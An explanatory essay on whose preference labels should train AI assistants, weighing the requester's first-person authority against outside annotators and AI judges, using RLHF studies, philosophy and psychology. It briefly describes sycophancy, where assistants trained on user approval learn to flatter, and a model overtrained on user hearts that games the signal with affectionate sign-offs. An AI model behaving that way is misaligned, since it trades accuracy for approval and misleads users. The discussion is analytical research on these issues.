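# Whether the person who asks should have the final say in judging an AI system's answers

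## Whose verdict on an answer should count

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train them partly on judgments of their answers, called preference labels. A label records which of two answers to the same request is better, or whether a single answer is good or bad. Training on many thousands of labels changes how the assistant answers everyone. A label can come from the requester, who wrote the prompt and will use the answer, or from an outside judge, which is anyone else who labels the answer (a hired annotator, an expert such as a doctor or lawyer, or another AI system). Requesters and outside judges can disagree, so a developer has to choose whose labels to collect and how much weight to give them. The requester has a natural claim to the last word because the problem is hers and she knows what she wants, but the strength of that claim depends partly on the effects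 of her label.

### From a label to a change in behaviour

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) points out that at this stage the model tends to reproduce the patterns in that writing, including harmful and biased ones. The main remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A convenient example is the version OpenAI used to make its InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

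Labellers first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained the language model to imitate them. The model then produced between four and nine answers to a single prompt, and a labeller ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons; a ranking of nine contains 36. From these comparisons the researchers trained a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, the score. Training adjusts the scores until the gap between two of them matches the odds that a labeller would prefer one answer to the other:

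P(labeller prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores correspond to a probability of 50%, a lead of one point to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. Each label in favour of A raises A's score relative to B's, and raises it more when B had the higher score.

In the last stage, the assistant writes answers to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model limits how much the algorithm can change the assistant to raise its scores. The InstructGPT team ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts without any human labels.

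A label records which of two answers was better, and the reward model generalises from it to other people's requests. The reward model receives only the prompt and the answer, not the requester's private context, which is the facts about her goals and situation that the prompt leaves out. If two people type the same words but need different things, the same answer gets the same score for both, unless the developer adds information about the user. Without that information, even requesters' own labels can teach the reward model only what people who write such prompts tend to prefer.

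The effect can be large. Hired labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But this result reflects only those labellers' preferences, so it matters who they were.

### Who has done the labelling

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to judge answers to prompts, most of which came from customers trying out its models. The contractors had to infer what each customer wanted, and they skipped a prompt if the task was very unclear. OpenAI also generally told them to skip cases for which they lacked the expertise. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeller who reads only the prompt may misjudge what its writer intended. For a similar reason, they stopped asking whether an answer was "potentially harmful", since this required too much speculation about what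 the customer would do with it. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which is respectable for a task like this, but that figure doesn't measure whether the customers would have agreed with them.

In the same year, for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic instead asked paid crowdworkers to hold the conversations themselves. A worker wrote a message asking for help with some task, saw two replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation. (In a separate set of conversations, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply.) The same person asked and judged, but workers met only half of the above definition of a requester, because they wrote the prompts but presumably seldom needed the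 answers for anything outside the job.

The workers did not check replies carefully even though they had written the prompts themselves. Bai and colleagues did not expect much fact-checking from them, and found that they often preferred replies with broken web links. The workers' choices matched those of Anthropic's own researchers about 63% of the time. The company had picked its regular workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, guessing that people who write well also judge well. It did not filter them by the quality of their labels.

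Meta has since tried labels from people using its assistant for their own purposes. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that expert annotators working from guidelines may not share the priorities of everyday users. Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, and the researchers trained a reward model on a million examples of replies with and without one. They counted replies without a heart as negative examples, but users put hearts on only roughly one reply in a thousand, so a missing heart is weak evidence of a bad reply. Hearts were also concentrated in certain kinds of chat, such as recommendations, personal writing and bonding with the AI.

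Han and colleagues combined a heart-based score with helpfulness and safety scores that came from annotators' labels. They gave the hearts a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, helpfulness 0.7 and safety 0.3. With the heavier weight on hearts, users in a live test left 28% more hearts than they did with no weight on them, but the helpfulness and safety scores fell. Training that went too far produced a model that kept ending its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". A heart records the requester's approval at the time of rating. People who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later, so hearts carry some information about satisfaction, but that is not enough to show that the replies served them well.

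The remaining kind of outside judge is a language model, which can rank the answers in place of human annotators, sometimes by applying a written list of principles. Coyne notes that this costs much less than human labelling and has done about as well or better on benchmarks in early studies.

In 2026 developers draw on professional annotators, users and AI judges. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is not public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference selection as one of its platform workers' jobs. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists user interactions, synthetic data and material made with experienced professionals, but has no separate entry for preference labels.

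Lambert also lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should label the answers, and he credits John Schulman, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, with inspiring the question. The worry is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user rather than give accurate answers or useful criticism. If people reward answers that please them, an assistant trained on their labels will learn to please. But having someone else label the answers is hardly workable in a live conversation, because the user's next message depends on which reply was chosen, and the conversation would have to wait for the other person's verdict.

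### The deposit letter

In an invented case, a tenant has moved out and her landlord has kept her deposit. She asks an assistant to write a letter to get it back. She also needs a good reference from this landlord for her next flat, but she does not mention it, perhaps because she does not realize the assistant would need to know. Under the example's deliberately generic law, she loses her claim unless she makes a formal written demand within a fixed period.

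The assistant offers two letters. Letter A is friendly. It thanks the landlord for a pleasant tenancy and proposes a chat about the deposit next month, after the deadline for a formal demand. Letter B makes the formal demand in time and threatens the landlord with court and a public complaint if the money does not arrive within days.

The tenant prefers A. A housing lawyer, who has read the prompt and both letters, prefers B. The tenant does not know about the deadline, and the lawyer does not know about the reference. A hired annotator with no legal training would probably miss both. The instruction to skip cases beyond one's expertise helps only if the annotator recognises this as such a case. An AI judge might well catch the deadline, but it has no more access to the reference than the lawyer.

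Neither label includes the reasons behind it. Training on the tenant's label raises the score of a courteous letter that lets the claim lapse, while training on the lawyer's raises the score of a letter that makes the demand in time but ruins the reference. The tenant probably needs a third letter, which she wasn't offered, that makes the formal demand politely. Lambert notes more generally that the winning answer in a comparison is often not correct, only better than the alternatives shown. A reward model may learn to value courtesy and punctuality separately if it has enough labels on enough different pairs, but it can't learn this from one pair alone.

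### The argument for the requester

The case for letting the tenant's label prevail runs through three premises:

1. Requesters know their own goals better than anyone else does.
2. Whoever knows the goals best judges best which answer serves them.
3. Whoever judges best should decide.

If all three premises are true, the requester should decide, and the developer should train on her label when it conflicts with an outside judge's. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

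The deposit letter example mainly casts doubt on the step from knowing the goals to judging the answer. The tenant knows better than the lawyer that she wants both the money and the reference. But to choose the letter that serves those goals, she also needs to know what each letter will lead to, and she is missing a fact that may cost her the deposit. The lawyer isn't necessarily a better judge, because he knows how to reach one of her goals but has never heard of the other. If the deposit is small and the new flat depends on the reference, letter A could be better even though it forfeits the claim. If the deposit is three months' rent and the reference is a formality, letter B is probably better.

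The requester's defenders also take a risk in relying on the principle that the best judge should decide. Suppose the lawyer asked a few questions, learned about the reference, and still favoured B for good reasons. He would then be the better judge, and by the same principle he should decide.

Many people would resist that because they hold a separate claim, that the decision belongs to the requester even when someone else would judge better. This claim does not rest on the three premises, so it can be true even if they are false. A tenant who has been told about the deadline and still wants to send the friendly letter may be making a mistake, but the deposit and reference at stake are hers. The claim is most plausible when applied to her choice of letter. It less obviously covers the label, because the label also affects the letters that other tenants receive.

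### Three meanings of "authoritative"

Someone who calls the requester's label authoritative may mean that it determines which answer is better. On this view, the better letter is simply the one she prefers, and she can no more be wrong about it than about which of two jokes amuses her more. This view is sensible for some requests, such as a limerick about her cat, where it is hard to see what else "better" could mean.

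A weaker reading is that the label is the best evidence of a separate target. That target might be her informed interest, roughly what she would want from the letter if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned clearly. Her label then has evidential authority, meaning that a developer should believe it because she is likely to be right. But it can be mistaken, and better evidence can displace it.

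Or the word may refer to the labeller's right to decide. A verdict with practical authority is one to follow because of who gave it, whether or not it is correct. (Coyne draws a related line among the roles that annotators play, with extension of the designers' own judgement as a further possibility.)

The readings give different results when the tenant learns about the deadline and switches from A to B. If her label defined the target, choosing A was not an error, because the target has since changed. If her label was evidence, the earlier one was wrong and the developer should discard it. If she had a right to decide, the earlier label stood until she withdrew it and the new one stands now, because the decision was hers each time. If she never learns about the deadline, the lawyer's greater knowledge can justify replacing her label with his only if labels are evidence. The three-premise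 argument switches between these readings. It starts from what the requester knows and how well she judges, which matter if her label is evidence, but concludes that she has a right to decide.

Developers mostly talk as if labels were evidence of what is good. Han and colleagues call hearts a proxy and say they do not claim to optimise users' true satisfaction directly. Bai and colleagues told their workers that lying is not helpful, and regarded the dead links as falsehoods the workers had failed to catch, which makes sense only if a worker's preference can be wrong. But the label is the only target in the formula that trains the reward model. The formula has no term for tenancy law or for what the tenant will think in six months. In practice, then, training proceeds as though the label defined what is good, and a mistaken label counts as much as a sound one unless somebody removes it beforehand.

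Bai and colleagues found a few such results when they tested their reward model on comparisons that researchers had written by hand. The worst case was a question about how American presidential elections work. The reward model strongly favoured a fluent account with wrong figures over a reply that admitted not knowing and suggested a web search. The researchers caution that these handwritten replies differ from the machine-written ones the model had trained on, which may explain part of the failure. Still, in all three of its confident errors on that test, the model favoured an answer that looked informative but was misleading.

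## First-person authority over one's own goals

The argument for giving the requester the final say starts from the premise that she knows her own goals better than anyone else does. Most people would accept this without discussion. The tenant knows that she wants her deposit and her reference, and she knows a good deal about her situation. Philosophers have offered several reasons for trusting her on those matters, but these reasons don't give her special authority on what effect a letter will have.

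### Why listeners take her word for it

If the tenant says "I want my deposit back", it would be odd for the lawyer to ask how she knows, though the question would be sensible if he made the same claim about her. Philosophers call her special standing to say what she wants first-person authority. In *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), a collection that opens with his 1984 essay "First Person Authority", Donald Davidson describes it as a presumption. When someone sincerely says what she believes, wants or intends, listeners presume that she is right, and they don't extend the same presumption to what she says about other people's minds. Davidson accepts that people deceive themselves and that other people's evidence can overturn what they say about themselves, but he holds that a person's word about her own attitudes carries special weight even then.

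An obvious explanation for a person's authority over her own goals is that she has had more opportunity to observe herself. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle held roughly this view, and thought people find out about themselves in much the same way as they find out about others. If he were right, a better observer could take over her authority, and an assistant with years of her messages might qualify. Davidson objects that people mostly don't find out what they want by observing themselves. He also points out that a person who has been wrong about her own wishes keeps her special claim to be right about them, unlike an eyewitness, who loses his standing if he turns out to be short-sighted or prejudiced.

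Davidson's own explanation starts from speech. Suppose the tenant says "The reference matters more than the money", and both she and the lawyer know that she holds this sentence true and that she knows what she means by it. Then she knows what she believes, but the lawyer may not, because he still has to work out what her words mean from what else she says and does.

Davidson gives a reason to presume that a speaker knows what her own words mean. He imagines two people with no common language who try to communicate. The hearer has only the speaker's sounds and the circumstances in which she makes them. He can interpret her only if she uses the sounds consistently enough, and if she does, they generally mean what she intends them to mean. So the hearer can never understand her language and also find that she is usually wrong about what she is saying.

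Davidson's argument supports a general presumption that speakers are right about their own minds, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular statement is true. He develops it for belief and extends it to desires and intentions because they nearly always involve beliefs too. Some philosophers think the argument explains why listeners should presume a speaker is right, but not how she knows her own mind so directly. The presumption is what matters to a developer deciding whom to believe.

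A lawyer who has watched many tenants back down might still say that this tenant doesn't really want her money and only wants to avoid a row. Davidson allows for this, since he accepts that people lack direct authority over their unconscious wishes. But he adds that psychoanalysts often treat a patient's eventual recognition of a wish as the only solid evidence that it was there. By that standard, the lawyer would need the tenant's eventual agreement to confirm the theory.

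### Deciding what one wants

Sometimes a person who says what she wants is making a decision as well as reporting a fact. In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, a summary of his 2001 book on self-knowledge, Moran (2004) separates theoretical questions about one's own mind from deliberative ones. One answers a theoretical question, such as "What is it that I feel about him?", by discovering a state of mind that already exists, and a deliberative question, such as "What am I going to do now?", by deciding.

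Moran argues that many questions about one's own attitudes are deliberative. Someone who wonders whether she believes it will rain normally thinks about the weather, not herself. Moran calls this feature transparency, and he calls an answer she reaches this way an avowal. An avowal has authority because she is making up her own mind, and she is responsible for the result.

Similarly, if someone asks the tenant whether she cares more about the reference or the money, she will probably think about the new flat, her savings and her chances with other landlords. By reaching a conclusion, she partly makes it true. The lawyer might have predicted her conclusion perfectly, but he could not have reached it for her.

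This strongly supports premise 1, because no amount of data about the tenant would let an outside judge decide for her. But it creates a difficulty for labels. The tenant may not have ranked the money against the reference before somebody raises the question, and if she hasn't, her label has no ranking to record. Clicking on letter A doesn't raise the question. She may click because the letter reads pleasantly, without considering the trade-off, and on Moran's account such a click would hardly count as an avowal of her priorities.

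Moran also discusses Sartre's gambler, who has to be realistic about his weakness and still answer for what he resolves to do. The resolution to stop gambling is his to make, but his friends may predict as well as he can whether he will keep it.

Some critics complain that Moran makes attitudes look too much like the results of reasoning. They have a point about tastes, since people don't find a limerick funny or a threatening letter unpleasant by deliberating. We ordinarily treat people as authorities on these reactions too, but philosophers have explained this authority less completely. Davidson sets aside pains and other sensations, and says only that his argument should be relevant to them.

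### What she knows about her situation

John Stuart Mill relies on a different advantage in *On Liberty* (1859). He writes that even very ordinary people have "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing" those of anyone else when it comes to their own feelings and circumstances. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false and, even when true, are easy to misapply to someone they know only from the outside. The lawyer may presume that tenants care more about their deposits than about their landlords' goodwill. Even if that is true of nearly all his clients, it could lead him to the wrong letter for this one. Mill adds that each person has by far the greatest interest in her own well-being, which presumably gives her more reason to get things right.

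Mill argues against compelling people for their own good, which is a separate matter from how much evidence a label provides. His point about knowledge is still useful, but it concerns information, which the tenant can share. If she tells the lawyer about the reference, he knows about it too, and he may even know more than she does if, for instance, he has heard that this landlord never writes references. She cannot hand over the decision about what she wants in the same way. Private context therefore includes both the requester's goals, over which she has first-person authority, and facts about her situation, which she usually knows better than others do but can get wrong.

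### Rudders and shoes

Aristotle argues in *Politics* that in some arts the user of a thing judges it better than its maker. He uses this idea to defend letting ordinary citizens elect officials and call them to account. He first considers the objection that only physicians can judge whether a physician has done well, and that only people who know geometry will choose the right geometer. He replies partly that a crowd may judge well together even if its members judge poorly alone. He also replies that the master of a house judges it better than the builder, a pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook.

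Aristotle claims this only for "some arts", and he doesn't suggest that patients judge medicine better than physicians do. His three users have also had the chance to try the product. The guest has eaten the feast, whereas the tenant chooses her letter before she sends it. After the landlord has replied, or has failed to, she would be much closer to the guest's position. (The pilot is a slightly odd model for a layperson in any case, since he is an expert in steering.)

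Dewey (1927) uses a related image in *The Public and Its Problems* that seems to favour the requester. He writes that the wearer of a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if an expert shoemaker is the best judge of the remedy. He is defending democracy against rule by experts, who he thinks lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve once they become a separate class.

Dewey's shoe image gives the wearer authority over the problem and the shoemaker authority over the solution, and an assistant's answer is usually a proposed solution. The image therefore supports premise 1 but counts against premise 2, the step from knowing the goals to judging the answer. Dewey also gives the public a role beyond reporting problems. He argues that ordinary people need not be able to carry out expert inquiries, but they do need to judge how the resulting knowledge bears on their common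 concerns. The tenant could similarly judge how the deadline bears on her own concerns once somebody had told her about it.

### Where the authority stops

Davidson gives the example of someone who claims to have noticed that the house is on fire. She has special authority on whether she believes the house is burning, but not on whether it is, and only partial authority on whether the fire caused her belief. In another of his examples, a person turns a key because she wants to lock the door and believes that turning the key will do it. She has authority on what she wants and believes, but the lock may still be broken.

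Letter A is like the key. The tenant speaks with authority when she says that she wants her deposit back and believes the friendly letter will get it, but her belief doesn't change the deadline.

First-person authority also covers only present attitudes; Davidson denies it to claims about one's own past or future attitudes. "I'll be glad I kept it friendly" is a forecast of the speaker's feelings, and other people may be able to make that forecast more accurately.

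The tenant has authority over whether she prefers letter A, and a defender of the requester could argue that this authority covers the label too, since "I prefer letter A" is a statement about what she wants now. But she prefers A at least partly because she thinks it will recover her money. If she heard about the deadline, she might stop preferring A while still wanting the money and the reference just as much. Whether A helps her get them depends on the landlord and the law, on which she is no authority. The limerick about her cat is different, because there may be no further wish behind her preference.

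### What people get wrong about themselves

Psychologists have shown that people make surprising mistakes about themselves. The best-known challenge to first-person authority is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study it describes, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row. From left to right, 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the shoppers chose each pair. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when they suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments, and that their explanations are mostly plausible theories.

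These mistakes concern the causes of a judgment. The shoppers presumably wanted good stockings, and nothing in the result suggests they were wrong about that. *Telling More Than We Can Know* quotes the psychologist George Mandler's view that in most such cases only the products of mental processes are available to consciousness, so people could know what they want without knowing how they came to want it. Critics thought even the claim about causes went too far. They complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined these processes, and a reanalysis of one related experiment found that its participants had some access to them.

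This does little to undermine Premise 1, but it does give reason to doubt labels. The shoppers who picked the right-hand pair were probably sincere, yet that pair was no better than the others. A requester who compares two answers side by side could make the same kind of mistake. If a developer then asks her to explain her choice, she may give a reason that had little to do with it. Moran's defenders could say that a shopper who cites the knit is giving a reason she is prepared to stand by, not guessing what caused her choice. That may be true, but the knit was no reason to prefer one pair, because all four had the same knit.

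Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested whether people notice when they are given something they didn't choose. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the photograph they had just rejected. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when the researchers included people who later said they had suspected something. Many of those who noticed nothing explained why they had chosen a face they had in fact rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards confirmed the effect and that participants had not just been afraid to speak up.

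*Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) found the same effect with jam and tea, which suggests that people did not miss the earlier swaps only because the faces were so alike. Participants detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the two jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

The participants were wrong about what they had chosen a moment earlier and why, and first-person authority doesn't cover either. But it is supposed to cover tastes, and someone who praises the grapefruit jam a minute after rejecting it can't have had a very firm preference between the two jams. Choice blindness therefore somewhat weakens premise 1 where a preference is slight.

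It is much harder to extend the result to aims that people have thought about. Johansson and colleagues, quoted in Futility Closet's *Choice Blindness* (2021), do not doubt that people can form "very specific and detailed prior intentions", but they deny that this can be taken for granted in everyday decisions. The tenant would surely notice if the assistant replaced her demand for the deposit with an offer to forgive it. She might well miss a swap between two equally courteous drafts, so her label on such a pair would be weak evidence even of her own taste. These experiments provide no evidence that hired annotators would be more consistent.

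People can also mispredict their own feelings. Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009), in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice*, asked 25 women to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some of the women saw the man's profile and photograph. The others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him, and their errors were about half as large. Most participants still believed the profile and photograph would be the better guide. In a second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel about another student's evaluation of them, and they were again more accurate when they knew only how someone else had reacted.

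Gilbert's experiment counts against a requester's forecasts of how she will feel, which her authority never covered, but not against her knowledge of her present goals. The experiment even depends on first-person authority, because the researchers checked each forecast against the woman's own rating after the date, and the useful advice was another woman's report of her own enjoyment. Still, it suggests that an outside judge who sent her own landlord a friendly letter last year may predict how the tenant will feel about letter A better than the tenant can, particularly if the two are alike. If the tenant resembles Gilbert's participants, she won't expect that advice to be much use.

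### The tenant's verdict, piece by piece

When the tenant picks letter A, several different claims may lie behind her choice. First-person authority protects some of them much better than others.

| What she might say | Her standing |
|---|---|
| "I want the deposit back, and I want a reference." | Full first-person authority. Others should presume that she is right, though she could be deceiving herself. |
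| "The reference matters more to me than the money." | Full authority if she has considered the question. If she hasn't, she still has to decide, and nobody else can do it for her. |
| "I like the tone of A and dislike the tone of B." | Authority over how the letters strike her now. The label is weak evidence if the two letters are much alike. |
| "My new flat depends on this landlord's reference." | Better informed than the lawyer, but she could be wrong, and the new landlord could correct her. |
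| "I chose A because it is polite." | Authority over whether she values politeness, but not much over whether politeness caused the choice. |
| "I'll be glad I sent A." | No special authority. People who have sent similar letters may predict this better. |
| "A will get my deposit back." | No special authority. The lawyer knows more about this. |

Her label combines these claims, so a developer who wanted only the ones that premise 1 supports would do better to ask her what she wants from the letter and how much each goal matters to her. Once the lawyer had her answer, she would still be the one to say how much of the deposit she would give up for the reference. But she would no longer have an obvious advantage over the lawyer in judging which letter is more likely to get her the deposit or the reference.

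## How well outside judges can stand in for the requester

The claim that requesters know their own goals best is a comparison with other people, so it depends partly on how well others can infer those goals. If a stranger could read the tenant's prompt and work out nearly everything she wanted, the tenant would still know best, but her advantage would be too small to matter much to a developer.

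An outside judge could misjudge the deposit letters for several reasons. The lawyer lacks private context because nobody has told him about the reference. An annotator who enjoys a fight might project his own preferences onto the tenant and choose the threatening letter because he would send it himself. Another annotator might skim both letters and choose based on a surface feature, such as neater paragraphs. These failures need different remedies. Telling the lawyer about the reference would fix his problem, but it wouldn't make the skimming annotator read more carefully.

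### Agreement by chance

Researchers usually test outside judges by counting how often they agree with the person concerned, which can make the judges look better informed than they are. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of stroke treatment, gives a good example. In it, 200 patients said what they would want in various imagined emergencies. For each patient, a surrogate (someone who would decide on the patient's behalf) tried to predict the answers. These are the results for a clot-dissolving drug:

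| | Patient wants the drug | Patient refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate predicts yes | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate predicts no | 4 | 1 |

The surrogates were right about 192 of the 200 patients, or 96%. But almost every patient wanted the drug and almost every surrogate said so. If the researchers had shuffled the surrogates and matched them with patients they had never met, about 95.1% of the predictions would still have been right. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance the judges achieved:

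kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

Across all four scenarios, the surrogates agreed with the patients 76.5% of the time, but the kappas suggest weaker agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On whether to join a certain kind of clinical trial, a question that split the surrogates evenly, kappa was −0.02.

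The surrogates were still useful despite the low kappa. A doctor who relied on them when giving the drug would have done what the patient wanted 96% of the time. They were right mainly because most people want the same thing, and many preference labels are right for the same reason. Hardly anyone wants a letter that gets the landlord's name wrong, so any careful annotator can label a pair in which one letter makes that mistake. The tenant's knowledge of her own goals matters most when people who type the same prompt would want different answers.

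### Missing context

In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) proposed HALIE, a framework that collects ratings both from the people who worked with a model and from third parties. Across 1,015 recorded interactions, the researchers found that models with better scores on conventional tests of their output were not always better to work with.

Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, tested whether an AI judge could choose as a particular person would after reading a description of them. GPT-4 matched the person's own choice 72.5% of the time on average, compared with 50% expected by chance. That average includes a dataset in which the description largely revealed the answer; without it, the figure is about 65%. On 300 opinion-survey questions, GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time, and a majority vote of three human annotators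 was right 63.3% of the time.

The near-tie suggests that the description limited both. Dong and colleagues point out that knowing someone is a doctor doesn't help much in predicting what she likes to drink. GPT-4 could partly detect when it had too little information. It rated its certainty at 80 or more out of 100 on roughly one in six survey questions, and it was right on about 80% of those. Models have improved a great deal since then, but they still can't use facts that nobody has written down.

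Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, studied judgments about emotions, which are closer to what first-person authority covers. They collected 729 social media posts from 123 people. For each of their own posts, people chose the emotions they believed it expressed from a list of 27, or "neutral". Six human annotators and five AI models then labelled the same posts. Agreement (kappa) between the outsiders' majority labels and the writers' own ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion.

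Half of the annotators for each post shared the author's age group, gender and race. Averaged across emotions, these annotators recognised an emotion in 29% of the cases where the author had reported it, compared with 24% for annotators from other groups. A developer who recruited annotators similar to its users would therefore learn only a little of what the users know.

The AI models recognised 50% of the emotions, and when they named an emotion, they were right about as often as the human annotators. The models had no more information about the authors' lives than the annotators did, so missing private context can't fully explain the annotators' shortfall. The annotators must also have missed some clues in the posts.

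The authors' own labels also have a weakness, because some of the posts were up to a year old and first-person authority does not extend to past feelings. An author who no longer remembers why she wrote a post may interpret it much as a stranger would.

An obvious remedy is to give the outside judge more information. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, tried this with a tool that writes research reports. Twenty-one computer-science researchers each brought three questions they wanted answered and five papers that reflected their interests. The tool inferred a profile of each researcher from the papers, suggested ways to tailor each report, and then wrote it. The researchers were satisfied with 73% of what it produced.

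Balepur and colleagues then gave four AI judges the same papers and outputs, along with six worked examples, and asked them to predict what each researcher had liked. They matched every disliked output with two liked ones, so a judge that always answered "liked" would have been right two thirds of the time. None of the four did significantly better than that.

The test was deliberately hard, since one of the two liked outputs was the closest match in style to the disliked one. Balepur and colleagues also acknowledge that a judge trained on more data might succeed. But the judges had everything the researchers had given the tool, and the researchers knew more than that. Some researchers rejected a suggestion because they doubted the tool could carry it out, a doubt no judge could have learned about from their papers.

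A developer could also try to infer private context from a user's earlier conversations. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had an AI model do this for real users and asked annotators to check the results. The model often inferred too much from a single request, such as concluding that someone was learning French because they had once asked for a translation. It also mistook the details of a fictional cover letter for facts about the user.

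Zhang and colleagues then asked which facts about a user should affect the answer to a new prompt. Three human annotators each picked about 20% of the candidate facts, while five AI models picked between 40% and 60%. The AI models agreed well with one another (an average kappa of 0.60) but poorly with the humans (0.30). A developer who finds that several AI judges all agree could easily mistake a shared tendency for a correct answer.

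These annotators were also outsiders, judging on behalf of users who took no part in the study. The results therefore show that AI judges differ from human ones, but not which of them the users would have agreed with. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that the user should ideally be the one to judge a personalised answer.

### What a user's complaint adds

Users often object to an answer in their next message. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much these objections help AI models revise their answers. They took 1,000 examples from real conversations and had models revise each answer, once with the objection and once without it. Another AI model, which saw the objection in both cases, judged whether each revision addressed it.

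The objection raised the share of fixed problems from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. The researchers then asked an AI judge, which saw the user's request but not the objection, to compare the two revisions. In the cases where only the revision made with the objection had fixed the problem, the judge preferred it just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. (The judge could also declare a tie, which counted as a failure, so 34% is not necessarily worse than guessing.)

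These figures have a serious weakness. When a human annotator checked a sample of the real conversations, agreement with the AI model on whether a problem was fixed was low, with a kappa of only 0.24. This makes it uncertain which revisions fixed the problem, and therefore how often the judge was wrong. The scoring is also biased towards the user, because it tests revisions against the same objection they were written to satisfy.

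Don-Yehiya and colleagues have better evidence from a second experiment, in which an AI model planted errors in good answers and wrote the objections. The human check gave a kappa of 0.81. In 55% of cases for the large model and 81% for the small one, the judge preferred the revision that had fixed the error.

Yet when the researchers showed the judge a good answer next to a copy that differed only by the planted error, it chose the good one at least 96% of the time, so it could evidently detect the error. But the revisions differed in many other ways. Those made without the objection contained relatively more changes to tone and formatting, which the researchers think drew the judge towards them.

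This experiment supports premise 1 less than it may seem to. Before testing the real conversations, the researchers removed any objection that reflected one user's wishes, such as a complaint that a pasta recipe should have been vegan. That eliminated about half of the objections. The rest concerned faults that anyone with the same question would want corrected, and a competent outsider could presumably have found many of them. The remaining objections show that users can help identify what is wrong with an answer, which is a different advantage from knowing their own goals.

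The users also gave explanations, which a preference label doesn't include. In a smaller test with planted errors, the small model fixed 49% of them unaided, about 60% when told only that something was wrong, and 81% when told how to fix it. A label is closer to telling the model only that something is wrong, so a developer who records only the tenant's click discards much of what the tenant could have contributed.

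### Projection

Relatives who make medical decisions for a patient know far more about that person than an annotator knows about a user. Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) reviewed 16 studies of how well such surrogates predict what patients want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that patients said which treatments they would accept in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and the surrogates independently guessed their answers. The review covered 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and more than 19,000 answers, mostly about treatment needed to keep the patient alive.

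The surrogates predicted patients' preferences correctly 68% of the time, according to the summary in *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*. They were right more often about situations involving the patient's current health (79%) than about dementia (58%). *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a more recent review, reports a similar median of 71% across studies. These are raw rates of agreement, so some of the correct predictions will have come from preferences that nearly everyone shares.

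Lack of information may be one reason for the errors, but it probably isn't the only one. The surrogates interviewed for *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* believed they should follow their partners' wishes, but they could not entirely set aside their own. The researchers suggest that different attitudes to risk may explain some of the mismatch. A cautious husband might know his wife's values well and still judge a dangerous operation as he would for himself.

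Other surrogates may not be trying to predict the patient's choice. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates, mainly white, educated American women, paid more attention to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. Such a surrogate could know exactly what the patient wants and deliberately answer differently. An annotator told to choose the "more helpful" reply could do the same, unless the instructions make clear whether "helpful" means what the user would choose or what would be good for her.

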